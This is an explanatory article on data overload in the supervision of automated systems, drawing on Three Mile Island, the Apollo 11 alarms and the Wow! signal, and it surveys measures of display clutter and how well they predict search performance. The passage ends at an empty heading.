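# Data overload in supervisory control and how displays can relieve it

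## What is data overload in the supervision of automated systems?

Data overload occurs when a person finds it extremely hard to pick out, assemble and interpret the small significant part of a large body of data. It happens in power-plant control rooms, aircraft cockpits, operating rooms and intelligence agencies, where instruments and databases supply far more data than anyone can read. The subject belongs to human factors engineering, the study of how people work with technical systems. Much of the theory comes from David Woods of Ohio State University and his colleagues Emily Patterson and Emilie Roth, who in the 1990s drew general lessons from years of observing people in control centers.

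Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, add two conditions to this short definition. The person struggles despite having help from tools and other people, and must produce a coherent assessment of a situation as well as find the right items. Patterson et al. treat overload as a product of the demands of the work, the worker's strategies and the quality of the tools. A count of messages or sensors therefore cannot by itself establish whether someone is overloaded, because an expert with a good display may be able to manage data that would overwhelm a newcomer with a poor one.

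### What a supervisor does

Supervisory control is work in which automation runs a process and a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. In one common type of nuclear power plant, for example, pumps feed water to vessels called steam generators, where heat from the reactor turns it to steam that drives a turbine. An automatic controller opens and closes a valve to hold the water in each vessel at a target level. During normal operation, nobody adjusts the valve by hand. The operator decides how much power the plant should make and monitors it.

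Suppose one of the pumps begins to weaken. The operator *monitors* the plant by scanning its readings and *notices* that the valve is open further than usual for this power level. The water level looks normal because the controller has compensated for the weak pump. To *diagnose* the trouble, the operator must choose among explanations that fit the readings so far, such as a failing pump, a leak or a faulty sensor. The operator then *plans* a response, perhaps to reduce power and start a standby pump, and finally *intervenes* and checks that the plant responds as expected. If it does not, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and the operator must start again with less time.

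Human factors researchers often describe what the operator needs as situation awareness, which Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides into three levels. At the first level, the operator perceives the relevant readings, here the water level and the valve position. At the second, the operator understands what the readings mean together, here that a pump is losing capacity. At the third, the operator projects where the process is heading, here that the water level will fall once the valve can open no further.

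Oury and Ritter, in *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems*, summarize a 1996 analysis in which Jones and Endsley sorted operators' errors in aviation by these levels. In about 75% of cases, the primary cause was that someone misperceived or never perceived the necessary information. Failures of understanding accounted for about 20% and failures of projection for less than 5%. The most common type of failure that Oury and Ritter list, at 35%, is that the operator has the information but does not attend to it, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem. In another 18%, the operator's picture of the situation did not match reality, and in 8.4% the operator forgot information after taking it in. All these shares should be read with some caution, because analysts who sort errors after the event know which reading mattered, and the operators did not know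 this at the time.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system had opened to let off pressure, but it then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators believed the valve was shut because a light on the panel had gone out, but the light depended on the electrical command to the valve, not on the valve's position.

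The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in 1979 that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and that the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. A computer printed the alarms in sequence to give the crew a history of events, but the printer ran more than two and a half hours behind and jammed at one point. One operator said afterwards, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," and complained that it had given the crew no useful information. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) quote his remark near the start of their diagnosis of data overload in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*

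The alarms had been a poor guide before that morning. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. When that many are lit on an ordinary day, a lit alarm does not necessarily indicate trouble, and operators have to remember which ones are usually lit to spot a new one. The commissioners counted this among the poor practices that the plant's management had tolerated. Their staff and government inspectors also found many instruments out of calibration and panel tags marking equipment that was out of service. Better display design alone would not have fixed these maintenance problems.

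Some important facts were also unavailable. No instrument measured the position of the relief valve directly, and the utility's quality assurance program did not cover the valve. The control room did have enough indirect evidence to infer that the valve was open, but nobody made that inference for over two hours. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the crew knew that the valve had leaked slightly before the accident, so the heat did not seem new. Pressure had risen in the tank into which the valve drained, but the gauges for the tank were on the back of the control panel.

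### The data availability paradox

Woods and colleagues write that most accident investigation reports include some version of the finding that the necessary data were physically present but no one could assemble the pieces to see what was going on. Their other example from a control center is the launch of Apollo 12 in November 1969, when lightning struck the spacecraft and the alarm lights in mission control all came on together. One controller recalled that "the lights were absolutely no help at all" in working out what had gone wrong.

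They call the general condition the *data availability paradox*. Computers let people collect and transmit more and more data, but people's ability to interpret it does not keep pace. Operators, engineers and managers all agree that having more data is a benefit in principle, yet they find that the volume makes it harder to locate what bears on their goals. A new sensor on a pump, for example, gives the operator a reading that is useful when the pump is in question but adds to the data they must search through at other times.

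In the example of the weakening pump, no single reading looked abnormal; the sign of trouble was a mismatch between two of them. Among *n* readings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A panel with 100 readings has 4,950 pairs, and a panel with 1,000 readings has 499,500, so ten times the data gives about a hundred times as many possible comparisons. Operators can manage the task without checking every pair because they know which readings belong together. Because they rely on this knowledge, an unfamiliar fault that links normally unrelated readings can defeat an experienced crew.

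The evidence for the paradox comes from field observation. Woods and colleagues draw on their earlier studies of space shuttle mission control, highly automated flight decks, emergency operations centers at nuclear plants and the systems that manage anesthesia during surgery. In each setting they found practitioners bombarded with processed data, most heavily when something went wrong. Each round of new technology was supposed to bring relief, but afterward they again found people struggling to cope. They do not measure how fast interpretation improves, and they state the claim at two strengths, writing in one place that the ability to interpret data has grown "much more slowly, if at all" and in another that it has not increased. The weaker version is enough for their argument, since the gap widens whenever the amount of data grows faster than the ability to interpret it.

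The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had earlier explained why such a gap should be expected. When information is plentiful, people's attention becomes the scarce resource. He also argued that a design suited to a world short of information may be exactly wrong for one short of attention. A panel that gives every measurement its own indicator, for example, makes sense when information is scarce.

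Intelligence analysts also face data overload. According to Patterson and colleagues, their work has much in common with supervisory control, because events drive it, time is short, and analysts must watch a changing situation for surprises. The main difference is that a plant operator supervises an engineered system whose workings engineers understand well, whereas an analyst follows a mixture of technology, people and organizations, including adversaries who may prefer to stay hidden.

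### From instrument walls to screens

In a control room of the 1970s, each pump, tank and valve had its own gauge or lamp in a fixed place on the walls and benches. Annunciator panels, which are rows of small tiles that light up as alarms, ran above them. The crew kept track of the rest with status boards, paper logs and charts that traced a reading over time. An experienced operator knew where to look for each item and could see from across the room that one needle in a row was out of line. Several people could look at the same instruments at once.

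These rooms also had serious faults. Each instrument usually showed one measurement, so operators had to combine readings in their heads. Panels grew as equipment was added, and some gauges ended up out of sight, such as those for the drain tank at Three Mile Island. Woods and colleagues themselves call the traditional boards and panels technologically crude. A computer can plot the history of any reading, calculate the difference between two flows, and bring together on one screen measurements that were once at opposite ends of the room. It was natural to expect that moving the data onto screens would relieve operators.

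A few screens cannot show everything the control-room walls showed at once, so the operator calls up one display after another while most of the plant stays out of view. Researchers call this the keyhole effect. Woods and colleagues found that users got lost in large networks of displays, options and modes. Scrolling alarm lists have a related weakness, since each new line pushes an older one off the screen, while a lit alarm tile stays in place. In *Advanced Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline*, prepared at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara (1994) warned that advanced control rooms could significantly affect plant safety because they change both the operator's role and how the operator receives information.

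People who work with documents have felt the same loss. In an experiment with professional intelligence analysts, Patterson and colleagues excluded one participant who would not complete the task without a printer. His method was to lay printed documents side by side and mark discrepancies on the paper, which he could not do on the screen. One participant proves little about analysts in general, but his case illustrates how a move to screens can unintentionally remove a way of working. US utilities have tended to modernize their nuclear control rooms only in part, so operators work with older analog instruments and newer digital displays in the same room.

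### Recall and precision

Searches, filters, alarm systems and summaries all select some items from a larger body of data. Two measures from the study of information retrieval describe how well they do it:

- Precision = relevant items returned ÷ all items returned
- Recall = relevant items returned ÷ all relevant items that exist

For example, Patterson and colleagues gave each analyst a database of about 2,000 reports and three to four hours to explain the loss of Ariane 501, a European rocket that exploded on its first flight in June 1996. The researchers had identified nine of the reports as especially informative. The fifth analyst began with a keyword search for the European Space Agency, which returned 725 reports. He then kept only the reports from after June 1, 1996, which left 419. He opened 28 of these, including six of the nine especially informative reports. His searches had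 not returned the other three.

If only the nine best reports count as relevant, his selections compare as follows.

| Selection | Number of reports | Best reports included | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole database | about 2,000 | 9 of 9 | about 0.5% | 100% |
| First search | 725 | 6 of 9 | 0.8% | 67% |
| Search with date limit | 419 | 6 of 9 | 1.4% | 67% |
| Reports he opened | 28 | 6 of 9 | 21% | 67% |

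Precision rose at every step, but recall fell only at the first search and could not recover, because he was then narrowing a set that already lacked the three reports. He also had little reason to suspect a gap, because almost everything he read looked useful. Of the 28 reports he opened, 24 were about the accident, so his precision by that looser standard was 86%.

The looser standard changes recall even more. About 60% of the database, or some 1,200 reports, dealt with the causes and effects of the accident, and 24 of those is a recall of 2%. Such low recall is probably not disastrous, since many news reports about one event repeat the same facts. A recall or precision figure means little unless we know who judged relevance and how strictly.

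Alarm panels have the same trade-off. Engineers who set an alarm for every departure from normal are aiming for high recall, but when a disturbance spreads through the plant, precision becomes very low, as the crew at Three Mile Island discovered. Making the alarms less sensitive may improve precision, but it risks silencing one that the operators need. Balancing recall and precision is harder in a control room than in an experiment. Patterson and colleagues could list nine best reports because they already knew the answer to the question they had set. An operator in an emergency has no such list, because the relevance of a reading depends on what has gone wrong, which the operator is still trying to find out.

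## Why is it hard to find what matters when all the data are available?

Woods and colleagues base their explanation of data overload on the difficulty of judging which readings are relevant before the fault is known. They present it in a 1998 report and a 2002 journal article, both of which begin by comparing three accounts of the problem. Each account leads designers to a different remedy.

### Three accounts of the problem

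Clutter is the simplest explanation, but Woods and colleagues reject the remedy it suggests, which is to show less data. That approach took hold in the early 1980s, when designers asked how much data a person can take in at once and wrote guidelines to keep each computer screen below that limit. One guideline set the best share of lit pixels at 18%. Woods and colleagues object that readings removed from one screen usually turn up on another, where the operator has to look for them. They also argue that people see objects, not pixels, so the number of lit points is a poor guide to how much a person has to deal with. In some situations, the missing readings will be the ones that matter. They cite a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult for crews because the critical reading is one that is usually unimportant.

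Another account treats overload as a workload bottleneck, in which people have too many items to examine in the time available. The proposed remedy is to give some of the work to machines, such as search tools that rank reports or software agents that notify the user when a certain kind of data arrives. Woods and colleagues accept that this account describes what many people experience. Intelligence analysts, for example, used to read every potentially relevant report they found, and now have to choose among far more than they can read. But the researchers had already seen that when engineers automated cockpits and operating rooms to reduce workload, pilots and anesthesiologists had to keep track of the automation and coordinate their work with it, often at the busiest moments. They conclude that automation is necessary but not sufficient.

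Woods and colleagues favor the explanation that people cannot tell in advance which data will turn out to be significant. For example, analysts would have considered reports about Laurent Kabila minor before he unexpectedly emerged as the leader of the rebels in Zaire's civil war in 1997. His old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda then became a key to understanding his rise. The remedy is to organize data around a model of the process people are watching, so they can see how one item bears on another.

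### How context changes what a reading means

Woods and colleagues call the underlying difficulty context sensitivity. What a piece of data means depends on what else is happening, what else could be happening, what has already happened, and what the observer expects or intends. They add that only some of these details matter. If all of them did, nobody could interpret anything. Operators struggle because the few details that matter change from one situation to the next.

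Their main illustration is a message that valve X is closed, in a plant where fluid flows to reservoir H along a path that includes the valve. The table adds facts to what the operator knows.

| What the operator also knows | What "valve X is closed" then means | What the operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | One component is in a certain position | Nothing yet |
| The valve should be open in the current mode | A component is in the wrong position | Open the valve |
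| Path A, which supplies reservoir H, runs through the valve | The plant cannot supply H by path A | Make sure that another path is available |
| Path A should be supplying H now, and the flow is below target | The closed valve is disturbing a process that is under way | Restore the flow |
| The level in H is low | The disturbance is affecting the reservoir | Restore the supply or prepare to do without it |
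| Another path is supplying H, or H is not needed at present | The closed valve has little effect for now | Attend to something more important |

Learning more can also make the message less urgent to the operator. The information in the last row cancels most of the urgency of the rows above it, so any fixed priority a designer gave the message would be wrong in some of these cases.

The significance of an alarm also depends on how far the operator has got in dealing with a problem. Suppose an alarm sounds for low water in a steam generator at the plant with the weakening feedwater pump. An operator who believes that all is well learns from it that the plant is leaving normal operation. An operator who has already noticed that the valve is open too far can treat it as evidence for a failing pump or a leak, and against a faulty valve sensor. It may also prompt the operator to consider a cause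 that had not come to mind. If the alarm sounds after the operator has started the standby pump, the diagnosis may be wrong, because the water level should be recovering.

### The 1202 alarm

Mission controllers faced this kind of problem during the first Moon landing, on July 20, 1969. About seven and a half minutes before the planned touchdown, the lunar module's crew reported program alarm 1202, which they had not seen in training. In Houston, controllers asked each other what a 1202 was.

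Adler, one of the MIT programmers who wrote the lunar module's flight software, explains the alarm codes in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998). The guidance computer gave each job a small block of memory. It had seven such blocks, and five larger areas for jobs that needed more space. A wrong switch setting caused the computer to keep scheduling jobs to process radar data that did not exist, until the blocks ran out. Alarm 1202 meant that no ordinary block was free, and 1201 meant that no larger area was free. After each alarm, the computer restarted, resumed the important jobs, such as steering the descent engine, and dropped the radar jobs. The MIT team had tested this recovery extensively.

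The controllers could not tell from the number alone whether to continue. Woods and colleagues quote a controller's account of the rules the team had written for itself. The controllers could ignore an alarm of this kind if it occurred only once or if the other indicators were fine. If it recurred and the other indicators were not fine, they should abort the landing. Some other alarms required an abort even if they occurred only once.

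They had such rules because of an earlier mistake. A few months before the flight, the guidance officer, Steve Bales, wrongly aborted a simulated landing over a computer alarm, as Pearlman (2016) recounts in *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies at 72*. The flight director then insisted on a list of every possible alarm, and Bales gave the job to Jack Garman, a software engineer who supported him from a back room. Garman wrote the list by hand and kept it under plastic at his console. Bales had a copy too, but during the real landing Garman was quicker to find the entry for the 1202 alarm, according to Howell (2019) in *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call*. The list indicated that a 1202 was acceptable if it did not recur too often. Four more alarms followed within minutes, one of them a 1201. Garman shouted "Same type!" and the landing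 went ahead.

Although what matters depends on context, people can work out some of that context in advance. Garman had put much of it into his list. He still had to judge how often was "too often," and he might not have made the list if the trainers had not happened to simulate a similar failure. The controllers' difficulty had little to do with the volume of data, since they were trying to interpret a single four-digit code quickly.

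### How people pick out what matters in a scene

People rarely feel overloaded when they look at ordinary scenes, despite the enormous amount of detail in them. Woods and colleagues argue that designers should learn how people avoid overload, and describe three mechanisms.

Perceptual grouping reduces the number of things to choose among. The psychologist Max Wertheimer wrote in 1923 that from his window he could in theory count 327 shades of brightness and color, but that he saw a house, trees and sky. Vision organizes these shades into objects before the viewer decides where to look. Rows of digits that all look alike offer little to group, so the viewer has to read them one by one. Woods and colleagues conclude from this that organization has to come before selection.

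Attention depends on both the viewer's goals and events in the scene. Someone looking for a friend in a crowd scans the faces but will turn at a loud bang. The eyes see fine detail only in the center of the visual field, while the edges pick up movement and change, which helps the viewer decide where to look next. Woods and colleagues suggest imagining a walk through a building in goggles that block everything except a few degrees in the center. The keyhole effect limits operators in a similar way, because nothing at the edge of view prompts them to look elsewhere.

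People notice departures from what they expect, so the same event can be striking in one situation and go unnoticed in another. They respond more to contrast and change than to absolute levels, but even a reading that stays the same can stand out. If an operator starts a standby pump and the flow does not rise, the unchanged flow reading may be the most important one on the panel. It will stand out only to an operator who expected the flow to rise, so noticing such departures depends heavily on experience.

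### The "Wow!" printout

To show that people can also do this with abstract data, Woods and colleagues use a page of computer output from 1977, when volunteers at Ohio State University were using the Big Ear radio telescope to search for signals from other civilizations. *The Big Ear Wow! Signal* (Ehman, 2007) describes the format. Each of the 50 columns covered a narrow band of radio frequencies, and the computer printed a new row about every 12 seconds. A single character gave the signal's strength as a multiple of the background noise, with a blank for less than 1, digits for 1 to 9, and letters for 10 (A) to 35 (Z).

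Jerry Ehman, one of the volunteers, was reviewing the printout a few days after August 15 when he saw the characters 6EQUJ5 in the second column. They meant that over 72 seconds the signal had risen from about 6 times the noise to about 30 times and fallen back to 5. Ehman knew that the telescope was fixed to the ground and that the Earth's rotation swept its beam across the sky, so a small, distant source would grow stronger and then fade in just this way. He circled the characters in red and wrote "Wow!" in the margin.

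*Arecibo Wow! II* (Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the data, reports that the archived record of that run takes up 74 pages of up to 82 lines each. Only six of its roughly 300,000 positions mattered. The layout helped Ehman because it left background readings blank and put successive readings from one frequency directly below each other. His training also helped. The newspaper reporter Kawa (1994) writes in *The "Wow!" Signal* that Ehman had looked over such printouts a thousand times and did not really expect to find anything unusual.

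The process was also fragile because it depended on a specialist who had practiced reading the printouts. He read this one about four days after the event because a technician collected the pages only every three or four days. The telescope received signals through two horns pointed at slightly different parts of the sky, so a steady source should have appeared twice, about three minutes apart, but this one appeared once. He couldn't tell from the printout which horn had received it, because the software recorded the signal's strength without the plus or minus sign that would have identified the horn. The volunteers added the sign that October, and Ehman lists it among the changes they should have made sooner. Most of the program's observations remain unexplored, according to *The Ohio SETI Program* (2026), so nobody knows how many fainter signals the readers missed.

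The printout is better evidence of human pattern recognition than of context sensitivity. Méndez and colleagues estimate that random noise in a day of measurements should peak at about 4 on the printout's scale, and apart from the "Wow!" signal they found nothing above 7 that day. A program with a fixed threshold of 7 would have caught it. Context was more useful for weaker signals. In records from January 1978, the team found two faint signals of similar shape that the volunteers had circled. The team matched these to small hydrogen clouds in our galaxy and believes the volunteers had recognized them as such after seeing them in several scans.

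Noticing the signal was also not enough to identify it. Ehman considers its origin an open question, while Méndez and colleagues favor a natural source. By September 2026, the Planetary Habitability Laboratory, which runs the reanalysis project, had again raised the estimate of the signal's strength but had not identified the source.

### How far the argument holds

Woods and colleagues conclude that how informative data are depends on how they relate to the world they describe and to the observer's expectations and interests. Their examples support this, but mix dependence on other facts about the plant with dependence on the operator's beliefs. In the valve example, nearly everything that changes the message's meaning is another fact about the plant, so a computer connected to the same instruments could work through most of the table without knowing anything about the operator. In the alarm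 example, the operator's beliefs matter as well, because the same alarm is useful in a different way to someone who already has a diagnosis.

They also state their conclusion more strongly than they need to when they write that "there are no facts of fixed significance." The Apollo controllers had identified some alarms that called for an abort whenever they occurred. These alarms had a fixed meaning only because the controllers' goal, a safe landing, was fixed too, but designers can still set priorities in advance wherever goals and circumstances are stable.

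On the relational view, a machine can in principle judge significance if it has data about both the process and the observer's goals. Woods and colleagues therefore need a further premise to show that machines may misjudge it. They give one in a shorter restatement written with Klaus Christoffersen, arguing that any machine relies on a model of how context affects significance, and that such a model can only be approximate outside trivial settings. The machine may then fail when events go beyond what its designers considered. They add that this is not an argument against machine processing, and they propose that machines help people by, for example, suggesting explanations they have not considered.

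This position is easier to defend than the claim that only people can handle context, although people's models are approximate too. People and machines also have to be compared again as machines improve. In 1998, Woods and colleagues wrote that people were the only known system that could focus on what is interesting in a natural scene, but this reflected the technology of the time.

Part of the argument is hard to refute, because no experiment can contradict a definition of informativeness as a relation. Woods and colleagues also distinguish between people's competence to find what is significant and their performance, which may fall short of it. This distinction lets them credit an observer's success, such as Ehman's, to human competence and blame a failure on the display. But people also miss conspicuous things in natural scenes. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris,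 about half the viewers who were counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. A better display may not help someone whose attention is fully engaged elsewhere.

Accident reports are also weak evidence against filters, because they describe cases in which people failed to put the data together, and nobody writes a report when a simple filter works. Hindsight can make a way of selecting data look worse than it is on an ordinary day. To find out how often filters fail, researchers would have to count the times they work as well.

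Some of their claims can be tested more directly. In 2002, Woods and colleagues claimed that new technology makes overload worse when its designers ignore or sidestep context. This would be wrong if a filter with fixed priorities helped people as much as a display built around context, even in situations the filter's designers had not foreseen. Their restatement includes criteria for such a test. A successful design should help people consider more explanations, notice important data they were not looking for, and keep track of conflicts between sources. The hardest test is whether people notice an update that overturns something they had accepted earlier.

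Even if all this holds, a shortage of time is a separate problem. Woods and colleagues describe intelligence analysis as suffering from both a workload bottleneck and the difficulty of finding significance. In the Ariane 501 experiment, an analyst who spent the full four hours reading only the roughly 1,200 reports about the accident would have had 12 seconds for each. Knowing which reports repeat one another would greatly reduce the reading, and that requires a judgment of significance. But an analyst who makes all these judgments correctly may still have more essential reading than the deadline allows, and will then need more time or more help.

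## Is a crowded screen the cause, and how is crowding measured?

People usually take longer to find an item on a full screen, even when they know exactly what they are looking for. This gives some support to the view, which Woods and colleagues reject, that overload comes from having too many items on display. A display is cluttered when the number or arrangement of its items makes a task harder. Researchers have tried to measure both, and their results offer some evidence about which does more harm.

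### The case for showing less

The number of items accounts for much of the variation in search time in simple laboratory displays, according to *The influence of clutter on real-world scene search* (Henderson, Chanceaux and Smith, 2009). If the target looks like everything around it and a person must check *n* items one at a time, they will find it after checking (*n* + 1)/2 of them on average, or about 10 on a screen of 20 and about 100 on a screen of 200. Neighboring items can also cover one another or make one another harder to recognize (Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano, 2007, *Measuring visual clutter*).

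*Development of a quantitative measurement on visual clutter in see through display* reports an experiment in which participants looked for targets in 45-second videos at four levels of clutter. The researchers counted any search longer than 10 seconds as a delayed reaction, because the pilot of a fast aircraft may not have more time than that. Delays rose from 1% of searches at the lowest level of clutter to 4%, 7% and 20% at the higher levels. Average search time rose less steadily, dipping from 2.8 seconds at the lowest level to 2.6 at the next.

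Showing less is also a practical remedy, since a designer can delete items without foreseeing every fault. It might have prevented some of the errors in Jones and Endsley's aviation analysis, where the most common failure was that operators did not attend to information they had. But we cannot tell from their categories how many of those operators had crowded displays.

### Density and grouping

The rule that about 18% of a screen's pixels should be lit expressed this view as a number. Woods and colleagues note that better screens have since made lit pixels an obsolete measure, but designers can set a similar limit in other units. On the text terminals of the early 1980s, the natural unit was the character. A common terminal had 24 rows of 80 positions, or 1,920, so a display with 480 characters had an overall density of 25%.

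Thomas Tullis, a human factors researcher, saw that overall density leaves out most of what a designer controls. In a 1983 review of research on text displays and a dissertation the following year, he added measures of arrangement:

- Local density is the number of other characters close to each character, with nearer ones counting for more.
- Grouping is the number of clusters that the characters form, along with the average size of the clusters.
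- Layout complexity is how unpredictable the positions of items are. It is low when labels and values line up in columns.

Two displays can each fill 25% of the screen with 480 characters, one spreading them evenly and the other putting them in eight compact blocks with blank space between them. The second display has the same overall density but higher local density and more distinct groups. When Tullis had people search displays of airline and hotel information, the number and size of the groups were the best predictors of search time. Density was more closely related to how easy people thought a display was to use. He recommended groups no more than about 5 degrees of visual angle across, or about 4 centimeters at a viewing distance of 50 centimeters. These results do not support a single limit on density, because a designer can change the grouping without removing anything.

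### Measuring clutter from an image

Tullis's measures are designed for characters on a grid, so they are of little use for a map or a photograph. Researchers calculate clutter in these images from the pixels. The simplest measure is edge density, the fraction of an image's pixels that lie on an edge. If 48,000 pixels in an image of 800 by 600 lie on edges, its edge density is 10%.

Other measures use entropy, which is the average unpredictability of a set of values in bits. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels that have the value *i*, then

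entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*)

An image whose pixels all have the same brightness has an entropy of 0. If half the pixels are dark and half are light, the entropy is −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit. The formula uses only the share of pixels at each brightness, so a screen with a dark left half and a light right half has the same entropy as one with the same pixels scattered at random.

Subband entropy, one of the measures that Rosenholtz and colleagues tested, is more sensitive to arrangement. The software filters the image to separate detail of different sizes and orientations, then calculates the entropy of each filtered version. The table illustrates this with rows of eight pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light. It uses the change from each pixel to the next in place of the real filters.

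| Row of pixels | Entropy of the pixels | Entropy of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 bit | 0.59 bits |
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits |
| 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 1 bit | 1.56 bits |

In the first row, six of the seven changes are 0 and one is +1, so the entropy is −(6/7 log₂ 6/7 + 1/7 log₂ 1/7) = 0.59. The irregular row scores highest, although it has no more light pixels than the others.

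Feature congestion, the other measure from Rosenholtz and colleagues, is based on the idea that the more cluttered a display is, the harder it is to add an item that will reliably draw attention. A red warning stands out on a gray screen, but not on one that already uses red, orange and pink. The software therefore measures how much color, brightness contrast and orientation vary within each part of the image. Edge density and subband entropy miss variation in color, and one of the team's experiments suggested that this variation affects clutter.

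Color is also central to a metric that the US Naval Research Laboratory developed for electronic charts. The Navy had put moving maps into its aircraft and was introducing electronic charts throughout the fleet, and designers tended to show everything that might interest the user. As Lohrenz, Layne and colleagues explain in *Feature Clustering to Measure Clutter in Electronic Displays*, the software starts from one color and collects nearby pixels of similar color into clusters. It then calculates how tightly each cluster is packed:

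density = Σ (weight of each color × number of pixels of that color) ÷ area of the cluster

A pixel of the starting color has a weight of 1, and the weight falls toward 0 the more a pixel's color differs from it. Suppose a patch of sea covers 100 pixels, 80 of them the starting blue and 20 a blue with a weight of 0.9. Its density is (80 + 18)/100 = 0.98. A winding shoreline might have only 30 brown pixels in an outline that encloses 100, for a density of 0.30. The clutter score is 1 minus the density, or 0.02 for the sea and 0.70 for the shoreline. The software averages the densities over all clusters and colors, weighted by area, to score the whole chart.

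Lohrenz and colleagues added a measure of saliency, or how strongly each feature contrasts in color with its neighbors. They argued that a chart full of small features is more cluttered when the features contrast strongly with one another. In their first check of the metric, ratings of 330 features on 28 images matched it closely, but they acknowledged that the check was weak because Lohrenz herself did the rating. In later map-search experiments, clutter in the whole map and clutter around the target both affected search time.

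### How well the measures predict performance

Henderson and colleagues tested the three general-purpose measures with photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. They hid a small gray T or L in each of 60 photographs and asked 16 students to find the letter and identify it by pressing a button. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. The table shows how much of the variation between photographs (R²) each measure accounted for.

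| What varied between photographs | Feature congestion | Subband entropy | Edge density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the letter | 27% | 18% | 28% |
| How often students missed it | 16% | 28% | 29% |
| Delay before the first eye movement | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| Average length of each look in the first second | 8% | 17% | 14% |

All these relationships were statistically significant except the one between feature congestion and the first eye movement. None of the measures predicted how far the eyes moved between looks. Edge density did as well as the others or better in most rows, even though it ignores color. The percentages are for averages over all the students, which are less noisy than any one student's results, so the measures would predict an individual's performance less well. Henderson and colleagues considered the effect of clutter relatively small.

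Other experiments have given very different figures. *Active visual search in naturalistic environments reflects individual differences* found a rank correlation of 0.595 between clutter and search time in immersive scenes. But *Regional effects of clutter on human target detection performance* compared four measures on natural scenes and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between overall clutter and performance, which corresponds to 4% of the variation. *Which emphasis technique to use?* tested searches of charts at three levels of clutter, and the level accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in search time. The figures may differ partly because correlations tend to be higher when the scenes vary more in clutter. The harm also depends on the target, since a large yellow symbol may be easy to find on a crowded gray chart.

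Clutter scores seem to be less useful when people must understand a scene instead of finding something in it. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) introduces a score that accounts for how little detail people see outside the center of vision. It predicted reaction times and eye movements better than two clutter scores, feature congestion and subband entropy. This matters for supervisory control because an operator diagnosing a fault, unlike a participant in a search experiment, isn't told in advance what to look for.

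### Asking people how cluttered a display looks

Crowding can also be measured by asking viewers to judge it. When the MIT team developed feature congestion, it had 20 people rank 25 maps by clutter, according to *'Clutter detector' could cut confusion* (2007) in the trade magazine The Engineer. People disagreed about what counts as clutter, but their judgments still correlated with the measure.

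Rating scales for cockpit displays are more detailed. In the late 2000s, David Kaber of North Carolina State University and colleagues worked with NASA on a scale for head-up displays, which project flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. Pilots rate a display for redundancy, colorfulness and overall density, and for how much its features stand out, move and vary. A combined score weights each rating by how important pilots judge that quality to be. The scale can capture movement and redundancy, which a measure calculated from one still image cannot. But it measures how cluttered a display seems to pilots, which may not match how well they fly with it.

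Recent studies have compared ratings of charts with image measures on a much larger scale. In *Eye of the Beholder*, Ellemose and Elmqvist (2025) had 318 people rate the complexity of 640 charts from the internet. The ratings had a correlation of 0.185 with subband entropy and 0.007 with feature congestion, though the correlation with feature congestion rose to 0.211 when the researchers left out one extreme image. Even a correlation of 0.211 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in ratings. Familiarity seemed to matter more. Pie charts averaged 2.2 on the 10-point scale and scatterplots 6.4, a difference the researchers attribute partly to how often people see each type.

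Image measures did better in another 2025 study, *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* Chu, Qiu and colleagues collected 349 people's ratings of 1,800 images and combined 12 measures in one model, which explained 41% of the variation in the ratings. Edge density contributed most, followed by the number of distinct colors and the number of corners. Feature congestion and subband entropy contributed little. This is compatible with Ellemose and Elmqvist's results, since they did not test edge density. The best measure also depended on the type of image. For heatmaps of continuous quantities, where color varies smoothly over a surface, feature congestion was the only measure that helped significantly. For network diagrams, edge density again did best.

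Visual complexity still has no standard measure in 2026, according to the conference abstract *Multi-Scale Structural Complexity of Pictures Correlates with Gaze Behavior*. In *Visual clutter*, Semizer, Gopu and Weiss (2026) varied the number of items in realistic scenes, their arrangement and the complexity of the surface beneath them. All three affected clutter, but neither the image measures nor people's ratings captured all three effects. Semizer and colleagues recommend using both together.

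### Clutter as a cost to the user

In 2015, the human factors researchers Nadine Moacdieh and Nadine Sarter reviewed definitions and measures of clutter. They found that some researchers define it by properties of the display, such as density, and others by its effects on the user. Moacdieh and Sarter combine the two, defining clutter as the impairment of performance and attention that results when high density, poor organization and a lot of irrelevant information occur together. By this definition, an image alone is not enough to measure clutter, because a reading that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another.

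Moacdieh and Sarter also studied physicians using electronic medical records, in an eye-tracking experiment published the same year. They varied the clutter of the records, the stress on the physicians and the difficulty of the tasks, which included noticing things as well as searching for them. With more clutter, physicians responded more slowly and noticed less. Stress and difficult tasks generally made these effects worse. Several eye-movement measures also reflected the effects of clutter, and Moacdieh and Sarter hoped that software might use such measures to detect trouble while a person is working. The noticing task makes this experiment more relevant to data overload than most, since an operator must often catch something without having decided to look for it. The experiment is also good evidence that clutter harms professionals' performance, but it does not show that deleting data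 is the best way to reduce clutter.

### Can adding marks reduce clutter?

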